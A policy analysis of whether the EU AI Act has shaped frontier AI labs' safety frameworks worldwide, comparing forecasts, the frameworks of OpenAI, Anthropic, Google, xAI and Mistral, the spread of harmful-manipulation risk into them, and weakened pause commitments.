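Most of the products that Europeans waited for were new consumer services, such as apps or agents, that handle personal data. Fable 5 was a new model inside an app and an API that Europeans already had. If the AI Act's rules for models were delaying releases, the delay should show up in launches like that one. One launch is weak evidence, but the other big model release that month fits the same pattern, since OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 delayed access for Americans and Europeans alike.

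### What the forecasters expected

The EU proposed the AI Act in 2021. In 2022, Siegmann and Anderljung thought parts of it were likely to have both a de facto Brussels effect, in which companies follow EU rules outside the EU, and a de jure one, in which other governments adopt similar rules. They expected the de facto effect mainly among large American companies selling "high-risk" systems, such as medical devices and software for managing workers, and thought it might extend to developers of large general models.

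Alex Engler was more doubtful in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*. He expected a clear effect for AI inside products that regulators already control, such as cars and lifts, because a factory saves money by building one version. For hiring or education software, he expected companies to follow the EU's rules abroad only where they run one connected platform, as LinkedIn does. A developer that builds a separate model for each employer could apply the rules only to the European ones. He also expected websites to tell visitors everywhere when they were talking to a chatbot, because a notice costs almost nothing.

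The central part of both forecasts has hardly been tested. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, in some cases until December 2027.

Siegmann and Anderljung got some details right. They foresaw that the EU might add rules for general-purpose models, which were not in the original proposal. They also doubted that Chinese rules would spread through the market, because companies already made separate products for China. Apple later did this with Apple Intelligence.

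Their forecast that a "Washington effect" was unlikely has proved less accurate. They reasoned that the US would not pass stricter laws than the EU, and Congress passed none. But a US government order took a frontier model away from users everywhere, and the filter that Anthropic added afterwards stayed on for Europeans. That effect came from the US government's power over a domestic company, which is not among Bradford's conditions.

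Engler's forecast did not treat frontier models separately, but his reasoning fits them well. He argued that software companies have less reason than manufacturers to make one version for the world, because code is more flexible than a conveyor belt. Pre-training resembles the conveyor belt, while the app around the model is ordinary code that is easier to change.

By 2025 the forecasts had become more sceptical. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, judged the Act closer to "experimentalist governance", in which governments that are unsure what works try different rules, watch one another and copy selectively. Crum gave three reasons why AI differs from earlier digital technology:

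- its risks are much less certain than, say, risks to privacy;
- companies may want regulation, because it helps customers trust their products;
- a few giants may not come to dominate the market as they do on the internet.

The last reason does not hold for frontier models, because only a handful of companies can build them. But the copying Crum described has happened. New York rewrote its law to match California's, and both laws require safety frameworks, which several labs had already written voluntarily. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which follows legislation up to June 2026, found that four measures for frontier developers recur in American and foreign rules. It also found that the US bills that became law mirrored industry practice, while more ambitious bills failed.

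The EU has a poor record on the de jure effect. A study for CEPA, a Washington think tank, found that few other countries were following the Act's example. Peru had passed laws modelled on it, and Canada and Brazil had unfinished bills. South Korea borrowed some of the EU's language but left out its heavy pre-launch checks.

*Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, a 2026 opinion article in The Brussels Times, is more hopeful. It cites a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of almost 3,000 companies, in which nearly half of those that mention the Act have their head offices outside the EU. This is weak evidence of a Brussels effect, because the analysis counts mentions rather than conduct. An American company that sells AI in Germany has to comply with the Act there, so it would naturally mention the Act to investors, whether or not it follows the same rules in Ohio, as the Brussels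 effect would require.

### Five labs and their frameworks

The labs' own documents are better evidence, because the EU's Code and California's SB 53 both require a safety framework, and a lab can write one framework for both or a separate one for each.

| Lab | Framework for its legal duties | Separate voluntary policy | Public reports on models | Harmful manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | One for California and the EU, May 2026 | Preparedness Framework | One system card for all markets | Covered, but "exploratory" |
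| Anthropic | One for California and "other regulatory requirements", December 2025 | Responsible Scaling Policy | One system card for all markets | Covered |
| Google | One, not divided by market, April 2026 | None | One model card for all markets | Covered |
| xAI | One, which cited California's law in December 2025 and the EU Code in June 2026 | None | One model card for all markets | Named since June 2026 |
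| Mistral | None published by July 2026 | None | One model card for all markets | No public policy |

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* combines the EU's and California's rules, taking from each what the other lacks. Its definition of "systemic risk" covers both the EU's systemic risks and California's catastrophic risks, and includes California's figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion in damage. The framework also commits OpenAI to publishing important changes within 30 days, which is California's deadline. Its list of four risks matches the EU Code's, as does its commitment to consider every six months whether to update the reports on OpenAI's most capable models.

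Some parts of OpenAI's framework still depend on where a model is sold. OpenAI Ireland Limited is the provider in the EU, and its directors oversee systemic risk "for EU purposes", while an American company is responsible in California. OpenAI promises to update its report when something undermines its safety case, such as a serious accident, but only for models that fall under the EU AI Act. That promise would not cover a model sold in America but not in the EU, although other parts of the framework would. If a model is sold in both places, the update rests on a single assessment, and Americans also benefit from any fix that follows.

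Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic was the first major lab to set out such a plan, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It wrote that much of the framework came from practices it had followed for years, and it kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document that can go beyond the law. Google instead applies a single framework wherever it releases a model, covering misuse, misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) and the automation of AI research.

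Mistral is the only one of the five with its head office in the EU, and it signed the whole Code. Yet the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) ranked it last of nine companies and urged it to publish a full safety framework. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and its seven reviewers also judged matters that the Code leaves out, such as military use. But on safety frameworks alone, Mistral got an F, while Anthropic got a B-minus. California probably did not require a framework from Mistral, because the company's 2025 revenue appears to have been below $500 million.

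Mistral may have a framework that outsiders cannot see. The Code's signatories give their frameworks to the AI Office, and OpenAI describes its published document as a summary of its European framework. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks, so a public framework is a better sign of what California requires than of what the EU requires.

Signing the Code does not always coincide with a better score either. Meta refused to sign and rose from sixth place to fourth in the institute's ranking, while xAI signed the safety chapter and fell from fourth to seventh.

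### Harmful manipulation, a trace of the EU Code

Most of what the Code asks for has a precedent at some lab. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) counts twelve companies that published frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul, more than a year before the EU's duties began. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the Code's safety measures with what labs already did. OpenAI wrote in *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* that signing the Code reinforced measures it had pioneered.

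CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, disagrees and says that the safety chapter goes far beyond industry practice. Both accounts can be right if each measure already existed at some lab but no lab had all of them. The Code would then mostly have brought the other labs up to the level of the strictest lab on each measure.

The clearest sign of the EU's own influence would be something that the Code requires, California does not, and the labs took up only afterwards. The best candidate is addressing harmful manipulation, which means using a model to distort people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale.

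1. In 2023 OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four serious risks in its Preparedness Framework.
2. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from that list, choosing to deal with it through rules on how people may use its products.
3. In July 2025 the EU Code included harmful manipulation among its four risks.
4. In September 2025 Google added it to its framework.
5. In May 2026 OpenAI put it in its new framework for legal duties, though not back on its voluntary list.
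6. In June 2026 xAI added it, with a footnote to the EU Code.

Anthropic fits the pattern less clearly. Its December 2025 announcement did not mention manipulation among the risks in its compliance framework, but the July 2026 Anthropic summary does. Either the framework changed or the announcement left the risk out. Either way, manipulation is in the document Anthropic wrote for regulators, while the thresholds in its voluntary policy cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems and automated research.

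The sequence is good evidence that the EU changed what the labs write, though the evidence is weaker for Google, which had done its own research on manipulation and might have added the risk anyway. The sequence shows only a modest change in what the labs do. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks, but says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation. It prefers to watch for influence campaigns after release instead of testing for manipulation beforehand.

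xAI (2026) names four risks and then explains how it deals with three of them. Manipulation gets a definition but no section of its own. The definition is nearly the same, word for word, as one in Google's framework, and xAI's passage on judging the remaining risk repeats whole sentences from OpenAI's. European rules seem to have reached xAI partly through its rivals' documents.

The dates suggest that enforcement mattered more than the duty itself. xAI said on 31 July 2025 that it would sign the Code's safety chapter (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025), two days before the EU's duties began. But the framework xAI published on 20 August covered only two categories of risk, malicious use and loss of control. Its December successor covered the same two and cited California's law, not the EU's. xAI's framework did not cover all four of the Code's risks until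 30 June 2026, 33 days before the Commission gained the power to impose fines. OpenAI published its combined framework on 28 May, about nine weeks before the Commission gained that power.

### Weaker promises under European law

The labs' safety policies became weaker in some respects while the EU's duties applied, which should not have happened if the strictest rules held everywhere. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model came near a danger limit. Anthropic made its change in February 2026, six months after the European duties began, with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

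Two months earlier, Anthropic had praised SB 53 for ensuring that labs could not quietly abandon their commitments. But its promise to pause was in its voluntary policy, and the law only requires a company to follow the framework it publishes to comply. Because Anthropic kept the two documents separate, it could loosen the policy without changing the framework. The separation may also have a benefit, because a lab legally bound to keep every promise might make fewer ambitious ones. The institute's reviewers, however, thought these changes had undermined safety frameworks generally.

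The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) would not necessarily have stopped any of this. Its safety chapter lets each company propose its own standard for acceptable risk and doesn't require a promise to pause in advance.

Google's framework shows how far a company can stretch that judgement. When Google decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it considers what other public models can do and how well their makers protect them. If a rival releases a model with few safeguards that is as good at hacking as Google's next one, Google can reason that its own release adds little danger and may need weaker safeguards than if the rival had been careful. This rule spreads the least careful lab's standard to the others in every market at once, the reverse of a Brussels effect. Google argues that some safeguards do little for society unless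 the whole industry adopts them. No one has yet tested whether the AI Office would accept this argument from a signatory.

xAI became less exact at the same time as it adopted the EU's vocabulary. In December 2025 xAI (2025) set two numerical limits for releasing a model. It had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it had to be dishonest less than half the time on a test of whether models lie under pressure. The second limit was very lenient, but an outsider could have checked it. Both are missing from the version of June 2026, which refers to "risk tiers" without setting any out. The Code asks for tiers that a company can measure, so xAI's framework moved closer to the Code in its headings and further away in its substance.

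Some changes made the rules stricter. In April 2026 Google began tracking some risks at an earlier stage and raised the level of security it wants against insiders and well-funded criminals, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The institute also found that five American companies had published fuller frameworks as the deadlines in California and the EU approached, though some lacked numerical limits, independent audits or a clear statement of who can stop a release. The laws seem to have made the documents longer and more similar, but they have had much less visible effect on the promises that would be hardest for a lab to keep.

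The documents that could settle the question are mostly secret. The AI Office holds the labs' full European frameworks, their reports on each model and their answers to the requests of August 2026, and California holds the summaries of risks from internal use. A lab might run extra tests for Europe, or give the AI Office a franker account than it gives the public, and nobody outside would know. Researchers can check part of this by sending the same dangerous requests to the same model from Frankfurt and Ohio and comparing how often it refuses. This would reveal a difference in filtering, but not a test that a lab ran for only one government.
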